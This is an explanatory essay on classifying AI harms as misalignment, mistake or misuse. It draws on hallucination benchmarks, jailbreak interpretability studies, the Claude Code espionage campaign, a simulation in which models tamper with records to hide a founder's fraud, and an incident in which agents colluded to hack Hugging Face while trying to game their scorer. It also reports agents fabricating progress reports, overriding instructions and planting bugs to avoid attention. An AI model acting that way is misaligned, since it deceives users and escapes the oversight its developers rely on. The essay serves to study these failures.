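Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude has an internal signal for names it recognises. A circuit in the model makes it say by default that it can't answer, and the recognition signal suppresses this circuit. When the researchers artificially activated the signal for an unfamiliar name, Claude invented facts about the person. This can also happen naturally when Claude recognises a name but knows little else about the person. Claude's internal evidence about what it knows is then wrong, so its confident answer looks more like a mistake than a bluff.

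Other models do carry useful information about whether their answers are right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that activations can help predict whether an answer is accurate. The large differences between current models also suggest that many confident errors are avoidable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures these differences with difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is

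*wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)*

In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 8%, and a model that declined every question would score zero. Models with high overall scores may still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score and answered 79% of the questions correctly, but its results imply that it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the rest.

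The rate can fall without a loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. (Both figures predate an October change to the questions, so they aren't directly comparable with those for Gemini and Claude.) The drop suggests that not all of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers came from sincere false beliefs, since a successor would be unlikely to avoid so many of those by declining to answer. But it doesn't show that the older model knew it was guessing, because the successor may also have become better at detecting its own ignorance.

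The hallucination rate can't settle that question either, because it counts every wrong answer the same way. A model that learned a misprinted date and confidently repeats it gets the same score as one that picks a date at random.

### A wrong date or a false claim to know?

When DeepSeek-V3 answered "3 July", it got the date wrong. It also implied that it knew the date, since the prompt had asked it to answer only if it did. A model can have plenty of information about its own uncertainty even when it has none about someone's birthday.

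Under the short definition, one of the two errors can therefore be a mistake and the other misalignment. If a doctor asks for a drug dose and a model invents one, its ignorance of the correct dose is a mistake. Presenting the guess as fact is misalignment if the model was aware that it was guessing, that this could cause harm and that its developer wanted it to admit when it was guessing. The same confident tone wouldn't mislead anyone in a pub quiz, where everyone expects guesses.

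Evidence of uncertainty has to come from the model at the time it answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates are good evidence that it had not reliably learned the birthday, but each attempt was separate, so the model could not compare the dates. A model's later admission is weak evidence that it was uncertain when it answered. DeVilling describes a model that gave the exact time in Tokyo and, when the user questioned this, apologised and said that it had no access to the time. Like o3's answers about its own hacks, the admission may have been a new judgement that the model made only when questioned.

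A model can also mislead users when its internal confidence is accurate. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence matches its results, but if it states every answer as a fact, a user who trusts it will be wrong 30% of the time. If the 70% confidence also influences how the model answers other questions, such as whether it would bet on its answer, one can reasonably argue that the model is knowingly overstating its confidence.

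### Indifference to truth

DeVilling argues that training on human ratings produces a "structural indifference" to truth, which he compares to bullshitting rather than lying. He takes the distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't care whether the words are true, whereas a liar needs a view about what is true in order to hide it.

This description fits a model that simply matches the user's opinion well. Such a model would praise an essay to someone who liked it and criticise the same essay to someone who didn't, whatever its quality. The description fits guessing less well. According to Kalai and colleagues, right-or-wrong grading does reward truth, and a guess is the model's best attempt to earn that reward. The grading doesn't measure whether the model is honest about how likely it is to be right. OpenAI also lists correctness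 as one factor in how it rewards answers, so training is not wholly indifferent to truth.

Under the short definition, an indifferent answer is a mistake if the model never considered whether it was true. If the model was aware of a substantial chance of being wrong and ignored it, that is closer to recklessness, which the short definition doesn't clearly cover. Under the precise definition, both are misalignment when they cause harm, because the indifference comes from training.

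A developer may use the word "misalignment" without asking what the model knew. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models review ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. The examples of misalignment include an assistant that insisted on the wrong location for an earthquake because it relied on outdated sources, and another that promised to work in the background and invented progress reports. A third answered an ambiguous request with spreadsheet code that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data.

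The short definition would probably classify these cases differently. The deletion looks like a mistake about what the user wanted, while the invented progress reports are better candidates for misalignment, because the assistant later admitted that it couldn't do the work. But the first remedy is similar for all three. The developer can reward the model for checking its sources, asking what an ambiguous request means and admitting what it can't do, without first finding out whether it knew its answer was unfounded.

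## What if a user has jailbroken or deceived the model?

Suppose a fraudster wants a model to write a message that looks as if it comes from a bank and tricks customers into revealing their passwords. The fraudster might use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbroken model may still recognise that the message is for fraud. The fraudster might instead deceive the model, for example by claiming to run the bank's security training, so that writing the message looks harmless.

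Both cases are misuse because the user deliberately gets the model to cause harm against the developer's intent. The table shows what else each case could be.

| | A jailbroken model that recognises the fraud | A deceived model that believes the story |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, short definition | Yes, if it also knows that its developer would object | No |
| Misalignment, precise definition | Yes, because a weakness left by training made it comply | No, if nothing available to it contradicted the story |
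| Misalignment, 2026 restatement | No, because it is doing what the user wants | No |
| Mistake | No | No, because a person intended the harm |

A jailbroken model fits the wording of the definitions of both misuse and misalignment, but it isn't much of an adversary, because it has no plan to behave well until testing is over. Testers can therefore find the weakness by attacking the model themselves. Shah and colleagues recommend this for misuse, and suggest giving testers advantages such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in more effort.

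### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

The short definition applies to a jailbroken model only if the model still recognises the harm as it complies. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this recognition in Llama and Qwen models. They recorded activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the prompt, after the fixed markers that follow the request. They put harmful requests that the models had refused in one group and harmless requests that the models had accepted in another, then checked which group the models' errors resembled.

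When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The activations therefore seemed to reflect first whether the request was harmful, and then whether the model would refuse it.

The researchers turned the first difference into a direction:

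*v = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests*

Adding *v* to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. To check that *v* represented harm rather than refusal, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding *v* changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding a separate refusal direction left it at "No".

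The result for *v* is good evidence, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence. "No" is the right answer about a cake, but the refusal direction also tends to produce words that express refusal, as the researchers explained in a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. In an example from slides by Zhao and colleagues, the refusal direction also produced "No" when the request was for a bomb, so it may make a model answer "No" regardless of the model's assessment of the harm.

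Jailbreak prompts generally produced a low refusal signal, but for some of them the harmfulness signal stayed high. In these cases, information about the harm was active but didn't lead to a refusal, even though the cake experiment suggests that models can use such information. This supports only half of the knowledge that the short definition requires, since a model could register that a message is fraudulent without registering that its developer forbids it. Zhao and colleagues call the signal a "belief", but they define belief by which group the activations resemble, which is less demanding than most of the philosophical accounts discussed earlier.

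Other jailbreaks seem to weaken the model's recognition that a request is harmful. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the request in most of the models it tested. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found both patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, depending on the type of attack. Even when the signal started low, it rose as the model wrote its answer, strongly for one type of attack and moderately for another. They conclude that the model "knows what it is producing". But they found this later signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may reflect what the model has just written rather than any judgement of it. If it is a judgement, a model could start writing an answer without recognising that it is harmful, then come to recognise this before finishing.

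People can also alter a model's weights to make it comply with harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared altered models that were about equally likely to answer such requests. When asked, some still classified the requests as policy violations, while others mostly no longer did. An investigator therefore can't tell from a model's compliance whether it recognises the harm.

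### The 2025 espionage campaign

In the best-documented case of deception, a group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into the systems of companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September 2025, and its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them, with Claude doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

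The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was doing defensive testing. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. According to Anthropic, Claude carried out these tasks without access to the wider malicious context. If so, the campaign was misuse without misalignment. As in the funeral example, the system lacked the crucial fact, but here the operators had deliberately hidden it.

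However, the report doesn't describe any test of whether Claude believed the story, and some of the work fits it badly. A security tester might copy a few records to prove that a database is exposed, but at one technology company Claude searched the stolen data for proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. Different copies of Claude handled different parts of the attack, but Claude also kept track of its work across sessions lasting several days and documented the attack as it progressed, so it may sometimes have seen much more than an isolated task. Anthropic later had to withdraw a similar explanation, based on what Claude said it believed, for the 2026 incidents.

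### Innocent agents and accessories

Suppose a smuggler pays a courier to deliver a parcel of drugs, and the courier thinks it contains books. Criminal law calls the courier an innocent agent and treats the smuggler as the person who committed the crime. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies this principle to an AI agent that hires people online to carry out parts of a crime, which is the reverse of the espionage case. He argues that each worker's liability would probably depend on what the worker knew.

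An accessory, by contrast, must intend to help or encourage the crime and know the facts that make it criminal. If Claude believed the operators, it was like the courier, while a jailbroken model that recognises a fraud is more like an accessory. This is only an analogy, because the law doesn't currently treat an AI system as capable of a guilty mind.

A chatbot can also encourage a crime without anyone deceiving it. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a person who encouraged Chail this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Chail hadn't hidden his plan, so if the chatbot understood him, it was not an innocent agent. However, its reply is poor evidence that it understood him.

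### When is believing the story a fault?

The courier's innocence becomes harder to accept if the fee is £5,000 and the parcel is leaking white powder. A model can receive similar warnings, and each one should change how likely it thinks the user's story is:

*odds that the story is true, after a new fact = odds before × P(fact | true story) / P(fact | false story)*

Suppose 99% of users who say they are testing their own company's security are honest. One of these users then asks the model to sort the company's files by their value to a foreign government. If one in 1,000 honest testers would ask for this, compared with half of all attackers, the probability that the user is honest falls from 99% to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reasonable belief that a user is honest can become unreasonable within a single session.

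By the *Model Penal Code*'s definitions, a model that carries on after this request could be negligent if it overlooks the warning and reckless if it notices the risk and ignores it. A model should also need less doubt to stop when the possible harm is greater. A 1% chance that the user is lying may be acceptable when someone wants help resetting a password, but not when the answer could help kill thousands of people. A model usually can't check who a user is, so its developer may have to restrict the most dangerous abilities to users it has vetted.

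A false belief is harder to excuse if the model talked itself into it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) measured a model's activations as it reasoned toward complying with a harmful request. The model showed some awareness of the danger at first, but its internal harmfulness signal weakened as it wrote sentences justifying compliance. Claude Mythos 5 had a better excuse, because its evaluators had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. But it also explained away evidence that its targets were real.

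Under the precise definition, gullibility is as hard to classify as the glue advice, because it could be either an unwelcome tendency in the model or a lack of ability.

### The founder's hidden payment

A user can also mislead a model while leaving the evidence where the model will find it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested this in a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked as an agent on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder closing his company. In one run, Marcus had GPT-5.5 send 11 investors a notice that the company had $180,000 to distribute. GPT-5.5 then read files showing about $217,000 in the company's accounts and a $35,000 "consulting fee" to Marcus. The company's lawyer had told Marcus not to send the notice until she approved the figure.

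When an investor asked why the amount was so low, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that blamed closing costs and left out the payment. Marcus then claimed that the line recording the payment came from a planning exercise and said he didn't want it there if anyone asked for the file. GPT-5.5 replaced the line with a general reserve for costs. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes to imply that the board had approved the fee.

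In the first run, GPT-5.5 never said that it saw fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it refused to send the notice and wrote that the $180,000 figure would "materially understate" the amount for investors. This suggests that it could recognise the problem, which would count against it under the test in OpenAI's Codex paper. It doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 recognised the problem in the first run.

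GPT-5.5 may have seen different evidence in the two runs, because it chose which files to open and another AI model played Marcus. In a third run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice and objected only after finding a document that subtracted the fee and warned against mentioning the $217,000 figure to investors. Smolin and Wilder found that even with identical evidence, a model's judgement can vary with the reasoning it happens to write.

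A model's failure to mention harm also doesn't prove that it didn't notice the harm. Lynch and colleagues conclude that models in their harmful-compliance cases generally failed to detect the harm. That is plausible for GPT-5.5, but the jailbreak experiments suggest that a model can register harm without mentioning it. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, wrote "Red flag!" and noted that it might be covering something up, then sent the notices anyway.

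The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the model created or changed a company record in a way that could hide evidence against Marcus.

| Runs with record tampering, out of 20 | Models |
|---|---|
| 20 | DeepSeek V4 |
| 19 | Grok 4.3 |
| 17 | GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 |
| 13 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
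| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash |

These figures are too rough to rank the models. With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 is about 43–82%. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that produced failures, working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and they used GPT-5.5 to judge the results. The figures also don't measure whether the models noticed the fraud, because a tampered record counts the same either way.

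### Does combining remedies settle what to repair?

Shah and colleagues would reply that their areas can overlap, and that a developer should combine the remedies for each area involved. Combining remedies works well as an immediate response. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks early, all without needing to establish what Claude had believed.

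It is less helpful for deciding what to change in the model. If a jailbroken model still recognises harm, a developer can use that recognition. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2, and on one class of jailbreak it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety model. Chua and colleagues trained models to connect the harmfulness signal with refusal, which cut the average success rate of attacks by more than three quarters. Neither method would help much with a model that believes a harmless story, because there may be no signal to detect until the evidence contradicts the story.

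Training GPT-5.5 to be more suspicious might reduce the fraud it misses but make it act without permission more often. In the run where it found the stronger evidence, it leaked facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer and warned the investors, even though Marcus had told it to stop. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids both helping with fraud and acting as an enforcer of the law.

A developer could find out which failure to repair by restarting copies of the model from just before the harmful act and telling them plainly that the payment was unauthorised.

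| What the copies do | Likely failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to continue | The model missed the fraud or believed Marcus | Make it check important claims against the records |
| Alter the file anyway | Recognising harm doesn't make it refuse | Train it to refuse when it recognises harm |
| Contact the investors themselves | It recognises harm but exceeds its authority | Train it to object openly and stop |

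The first result would need careful interpretation, because the added statement also hints that someone disapproves. A model that had recognised the fraud all along might refuse only after that hint.

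## Whose knowledge counts when many components or agents act?

GPT-5.5 worked for Marcus as a single agent, so investigators at least knew whose knowledge to look for. This is less obvious in many AI products, which may combine a planner that divides up a task, sub-agents that each do part of it, tools, a memory that keeps notes between sessions, and a classifier that blocks unsafe actions. By 2026, according to Mukherjee and Chang, leading providers had built sub-agents into their standard tools for software developers. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material.

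Google DeepMind's rule depends on what "the AI system" knew, but the boundaries of a system like this are hard to define. Suppose the classifier rates a command as 90% likely to be dangerous but blocks only commands rated above 95%. The classifier's rating is then available within the product, but the agent running the command doesn't receive it.

Dividing a task also divides the information needed to do it safely. A sub-agent working on one subproblem may not receive the goals and constraints given to the planner. If it causes harm for that reason, the harm fits Shah and colleagues' account of mistakes, because the sub-agent lacked information.

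### Three agents and a server

Suppose a hospital uses three agents to clean up its servers. The records agent lists what each server holds, and knows that server 12 holds patient records. The script agent writes the clean-up commands. It knows that one of them will erase server 12, but believes the server is a spare. The runner executes commands without knowing what they do. All three know that their developer wants to keep patient records. The runner executes the command that erases server 12, and the records are lost.

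Under the short definition, the verdict depends on whose knowledge counts. An acting-agent rule counts only what the runner knew. Under an any-agent rule, the test is whether any one agent knew that the command would destroy patient records. A pooling rule counts whatever follows from the agents' combined knowledge. A communication rule counts what the runner knew and whatever the other agents sent it, even if the runner didn't take it in. The table applies these rules to the original case and three variations.

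| What the agents told one another | Acting agent | Any agent | Pooling | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the records or the erasure | Mistake | Mistake | Misalignment | Mistake |
| The records agent warned the script agent, which sent the command anyway | Mistake | Misalignment | Misalignment | Mistake |
| Both facts were in a long log sent to the runner, which overlooked them | Mistake | Mistake | Misalignment | Misalignment |
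| Both agents told the runner, and it understood | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |

In the original case, the harm counts as misalignment only if we pool the agents' knowledge. Together, the two facts imply that the command will destroy patient records, but no agent drew that conclusion. None of the agents was working against the developer, and a realistic rehearsal with dummy records would probably expose the fault. Pooling also becomes less informative as products grow, because the more agents there are, the more likely their combined facts are to imply any given harm. Pooling requires a way to settle disagreements too, such as whether server 12 was in use, as the records agent believed, or a spare, as the script agent believed.

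The acting-agent rule works badly when the records agent has warned the script agent. The script agent then knows what the command will do and gets the runner to run it, much as a smuggler uses an unsuspecting courier. If engineers called this a mistake, they might fix the runner and leave the script agent alone. The any-agent rule avoids this problem but needs a limit. The harm shouldn't count as misalignment just because an agent that took no part in the deletion knew about the danger, so a better test is whether any agent that *contributed* to the harm knew enough.

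The communication rule is the easiest to apply, because investigators can read messages but need probes or replays to find out what an agent knew. But an agent can receive a warning and lose track of it, as Claude Mythos 5 seemed to do with reminders about scope. A developer could also avoid a finding of misalignment by building agents that share very little information with one another.

Under the precise definition, whether the harm in the original case counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is only the runner, the contents of server 12 are a fact about its surroundings that nobody gave it, like the funeral, and the harm is a mistake. If the system is all three agents, it contains both facts. A probe that read the activations of the records agent and the script agent together could in principle predict the loss, so the harm could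 count as misalignment. But the probe would be combining facts that the agents never combined, so its success would be weak evidence that they knew the loss would happen.

### How the law combines what employees know

Courts have a similar problem with companies, where each employee may know only some of the relevant facts. Perrier describes two main approaches. Under the identification doctrine, a court looks at what the company's "directing mind and will" knew. Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, it can combine what several people knew. For an AI product, the identification doctrine would count only the planner's knowledge, while the collective-knowledge doctrine resembles pooling.

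The best-known American case on collective knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank didn't file the reports that the law required. The trial judge told the jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. In the court's view, a company that divides its work into small parts can't plead ignorance just because no single employee understood the whole. But the jury also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, which required something beyond the employees' combined knowledge, such as flagrant indifference to its reporting duties.

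Critics object that pooling knowledge can create a guilty state of mind that nobody had. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeals court rejected a collective-knowledge instruction in a civil fraud case. The court said the instruction would let a plaintiff prove knowledge by combining innocent facts held by people who didn't know what the others were doing.

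Perrier's proposal to measure what an organisation knows, described earlier for a trading agent, is one way to separate these cases. A company has *actual* knowledge of a fact once it has run a reliable enough procedure to establish it. For example, if a medical-device maker's monitoring system finds a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted level, the company knows of a potential safety defect. A company has *constructive* knowledge if such a procedure was available but the company failed to use it.

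The hospital's agents could have used one. Suppose they needed to retrieve the list of server contents, write an answer from it and verify the answer, with a 5% chance of error at each step. If the errors are independent, the total error rate is

*1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%*

If the check takes six seconds and the reference time is 60 seconds, Perrier's score is

*(1 − 0.143) / (1 + 6/60) ≈ 0.78*

With a threshold of 0.7, the organisation would have constructive knowledge that the command would destroy patient records, but not actual knowledge, because nobody ran the check.

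Constructive knowledge is a good reason to hold the developer responsible, since the developer decided what the agents could ask one another. Similarly, the duty in the bank case fell on an organisation that could have rearranged its work. Constructive knowledge is a much weaker reason to call the agents misaligned, because they did not have the information, even though they could have found it. But the case for requiring agents to check is stronger than it would be for employees, because a developer can easily make an agent look up a server's contents before each deletion, while a bank can't have every teller consult every colleague.

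### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program using a specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

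About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't aware of the attack while its agents were carrying it out.

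The comparison with a company fits this case unusually well. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" in which a leading agent assigned jobs. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the leading agent.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring software. METR had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

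| Motive for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't check these classifications in detail, but the main motive seems to have been based on a false belief. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents therefore spread a false belief along with the facts on the message board, and anyone who pooled their knowledge would have to separate the two.

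The agents were less confused about whether the attack was allowed. METR ran classifiers over 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often recognised their own or other agents' behaviour as unintended. It found no case of an agent deciding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

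Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

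No agent tried to alert a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead. Agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

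All four rules point to misalignment for the agents that recognised the attack as unauthorised and continued. Unlike in the hospital, where the crucial knowledge was divided among the agents, many agents here had it individually, so it doesn't need to be pooled. There is stronger evidence that they knew the attack was unwanted than that they knew what harm it would do, although the agent that spared Hugging Face's machines clearly recognised some of the danger.

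The rules could still disagree about other participants. An agent that took a narrow job from a coordinator might not have understood its purpose. The agent's part would then be a mistake under the acting-agent rule, but possibly misalignment under the communication rule if it had received messages that explained the attack. METR looked for this kind of understanding in too few transcripts to show how many of the 700 agents were in that position.

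The investigation had other limits. METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. It found that these copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One copy failed to make clear that a change an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code was malicious. Another partly excused the change because other agents on the board had approved it, although they had no authority to do so. OpenAI had also shut down the main model, so METR couldn't question it. Nor could METR replay that model's decisions with clearer facts or instructions, which Anthropic did for its own incidents.

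### Where structural risk begins

Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural only if it would still have happened if one person had acted differently or one system had been better aligned or controlled. Suppose hundreds of hospitals use purchasing agents, and a rumour of a drug shortage leads each agent to order three months' supply. The orders then cause the shortage. Each agent did what its hospital wanted, and changing one agent would not have prevented the shortage, so the remedy would have to cover the whole market, for example by limiting order sizes.

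Whether the Hugging Face attack meets this test depends on what counts as one system. If each agent is a system, the attack looks structural, since one agent refused and the attack went ahead without it. If all copies of a model are one system, the attack looks like misalignment, because retraining the main model would have changed about 95% of the agents involved. Treating the copies as one system makes more sense for a developer, who trains the model rather than each copy. Better isolation might also have prevented the attack, since the agents organised it through a channel OpenAI had not intended them to use.

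A harm that no agent fully understood may not fit either category. Suppose the hospital loses its records over six months instead of in one afternoon. The records agent gradually moves patient files to server 12, the script agent builds up a list of servers it believes are idle, and the runner eventually erases every server on the list.

The harm is not misuse, because nobody asked for it. Under the short definition, it is not misalignment unless someone pools the agents' knowledge. It is probably not a mistake, because a mistake has to come from a fairly short sequence of outputs, and six months is too long. It isn't structural either, because a single check by the runner would have prevented it.

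The developer still has to choose a remedy. The one for the afternoon version works here too, because the runner can check what a server holds before erasing it, however long the plan took to develop. Pooling is more useful for designing such checks than for assigning blame. Engineers can ask which facts would have stopped the deletion if one agent had known them all, then make sure the runner receives those facts before it acts.

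## Do more aware models turn mistakes into misalignment?

A runner that learns that server 12 holds patient records may refuse to erase it, and the hospital keeps its files. But if the runner erases the server anyway, the hospital loses the same records it would have lost had the runner not known, and under the short definition the loss is now misalignment instead of a mistake. As models get better at noticing the effects of their actions, a developer could therefore see its count of misaligned harms rise while its models do less damage.

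### A hundred harms

Suppose a company's agents cause 100 harms a year, 80 of them unknowing and 20 knowing. A better-informed model then takes over the same work. Let *a* be the share of the 80 unknowing harms that the new model would see coming, and *r* the share of those that it would then avoid. If nothing else changes, the new totals are

*mistakes = 80 × (1 − a)*

*misalignment = 20 + 80 × a × (1 − r)*

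The table assumes that the new model sees 60 of the 80 coming, so *a* is 75%.

| How often the new model refrains once it knows | Mistakes | Misalignment | Total harms | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Old model, for comparison) | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Always | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 20 | 26 | 46 | 57% |
| Half the time | 20 | 50 | 70 | 71% |
| Never | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80% |

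The misaligned share of harms rises even if the new model always refrains from the harms the old one caused by mistake, because only the harms done knowingly remain. If it refrains 90% of the time, the company records 30% more misalignment, even though total harm falls by more than half.

In the last row, the agents act exactly as they did before, but the company now classifies 60 of their acts as misalignment instead of mistakes. It has learned that the agents cause these harms even when they know about them, which it couldn't tell from the old model because that model didn't know. The company also needs a different remedy for those 60 harms, since giving the agents more information won't prevent them.

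The most useful number is therefore *r*, which neither count measures. A developer could estimate it by replaying old mistakes and giving the model the missing fact. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar with the July attack. Giving Claude Mythos 5 facts about the maintainer did not stop it, so *r* was close to zero in that case.

The example leaves out new harms that awareness makes possible. A model that understands its surroundings better may find opportunities that the old one missed, and reward hacking already looks more strategic in stronger models. So a rising count can also mean worse behaviour, and we need the total to tell whether it does.

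Fewer harms would change category under the precise definition, because it already counts a biased loan decision as misalignment whether or not the model knows about the harm. Greater awareness would mainly reclassify cases like the funeral joke, where the missing fact was outside the system. If someone told the assistant about the funeral and it made the joke anyway, its insensitivity would be the cause of the harm, and the joke would count as misalignment.

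### Errors that serve no goal

A model can also fail without working towards anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of models' error is like this. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by error the "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its answers are right on average but individually wrong.

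Suppose three agents each place four orders for a ward that needs 100 doses of a drug. All three have an average squared error of 100.

| Orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 86, 98, 86, 98 | 92 | 64 | 36 | 0.36 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Multiple-choice answers have no such average, so for those the researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to each option:

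*error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]*

Here *y* is the right answer, *f* is the model's set of probabilities on one attempt, and *f̄* is a type of average of *f* over all attempts. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and *E* is the average over attempts. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second to variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, real software problems, and safety questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were much less consistent than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

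As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

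Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number but did not change the bias. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent erasing a server can't average its attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. An untrusted insider would be a poor model for such a system. Shields and human approval, which Shah and colleagues recommend for mistakes, would suit it better because they don't depend on why the system failed.

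However, the experiments don't show that wrong goals will be rare. They needed tasks with a clear right answer, so they could not measure hidden goals, and the models date from 2025. The researchers divide bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it will dominate where rewards are faulty, as more capable models reduce the other errors. They therefore recommend relatively more work on reward hacking.

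### Consistently ignorant

*The Hot Mess of AI* treats consistent errors as misalignment. Under the short definition, those errors would often count as mistakes, because a model can be consistently wrong without knowing it.

| | The model didn't know | The model knew |
|---|---|---|
| **It fails the same way every time** | It repeats a misprinted drug dose to every doctor | It reads the maintenance report and overloads the line whenever demand is high |
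| **It fails only sometimes, or in different ways** | It gives a different wrong birthday on each attempt | It plants a bug in one job out of 20 to avoid attention |

The saboteur in the last cell would look like a hot mess. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and suppose that a model fails on a share *p* of its attempts at a task. Then

*bias² = p²*

*variance = p × (1 − p)*

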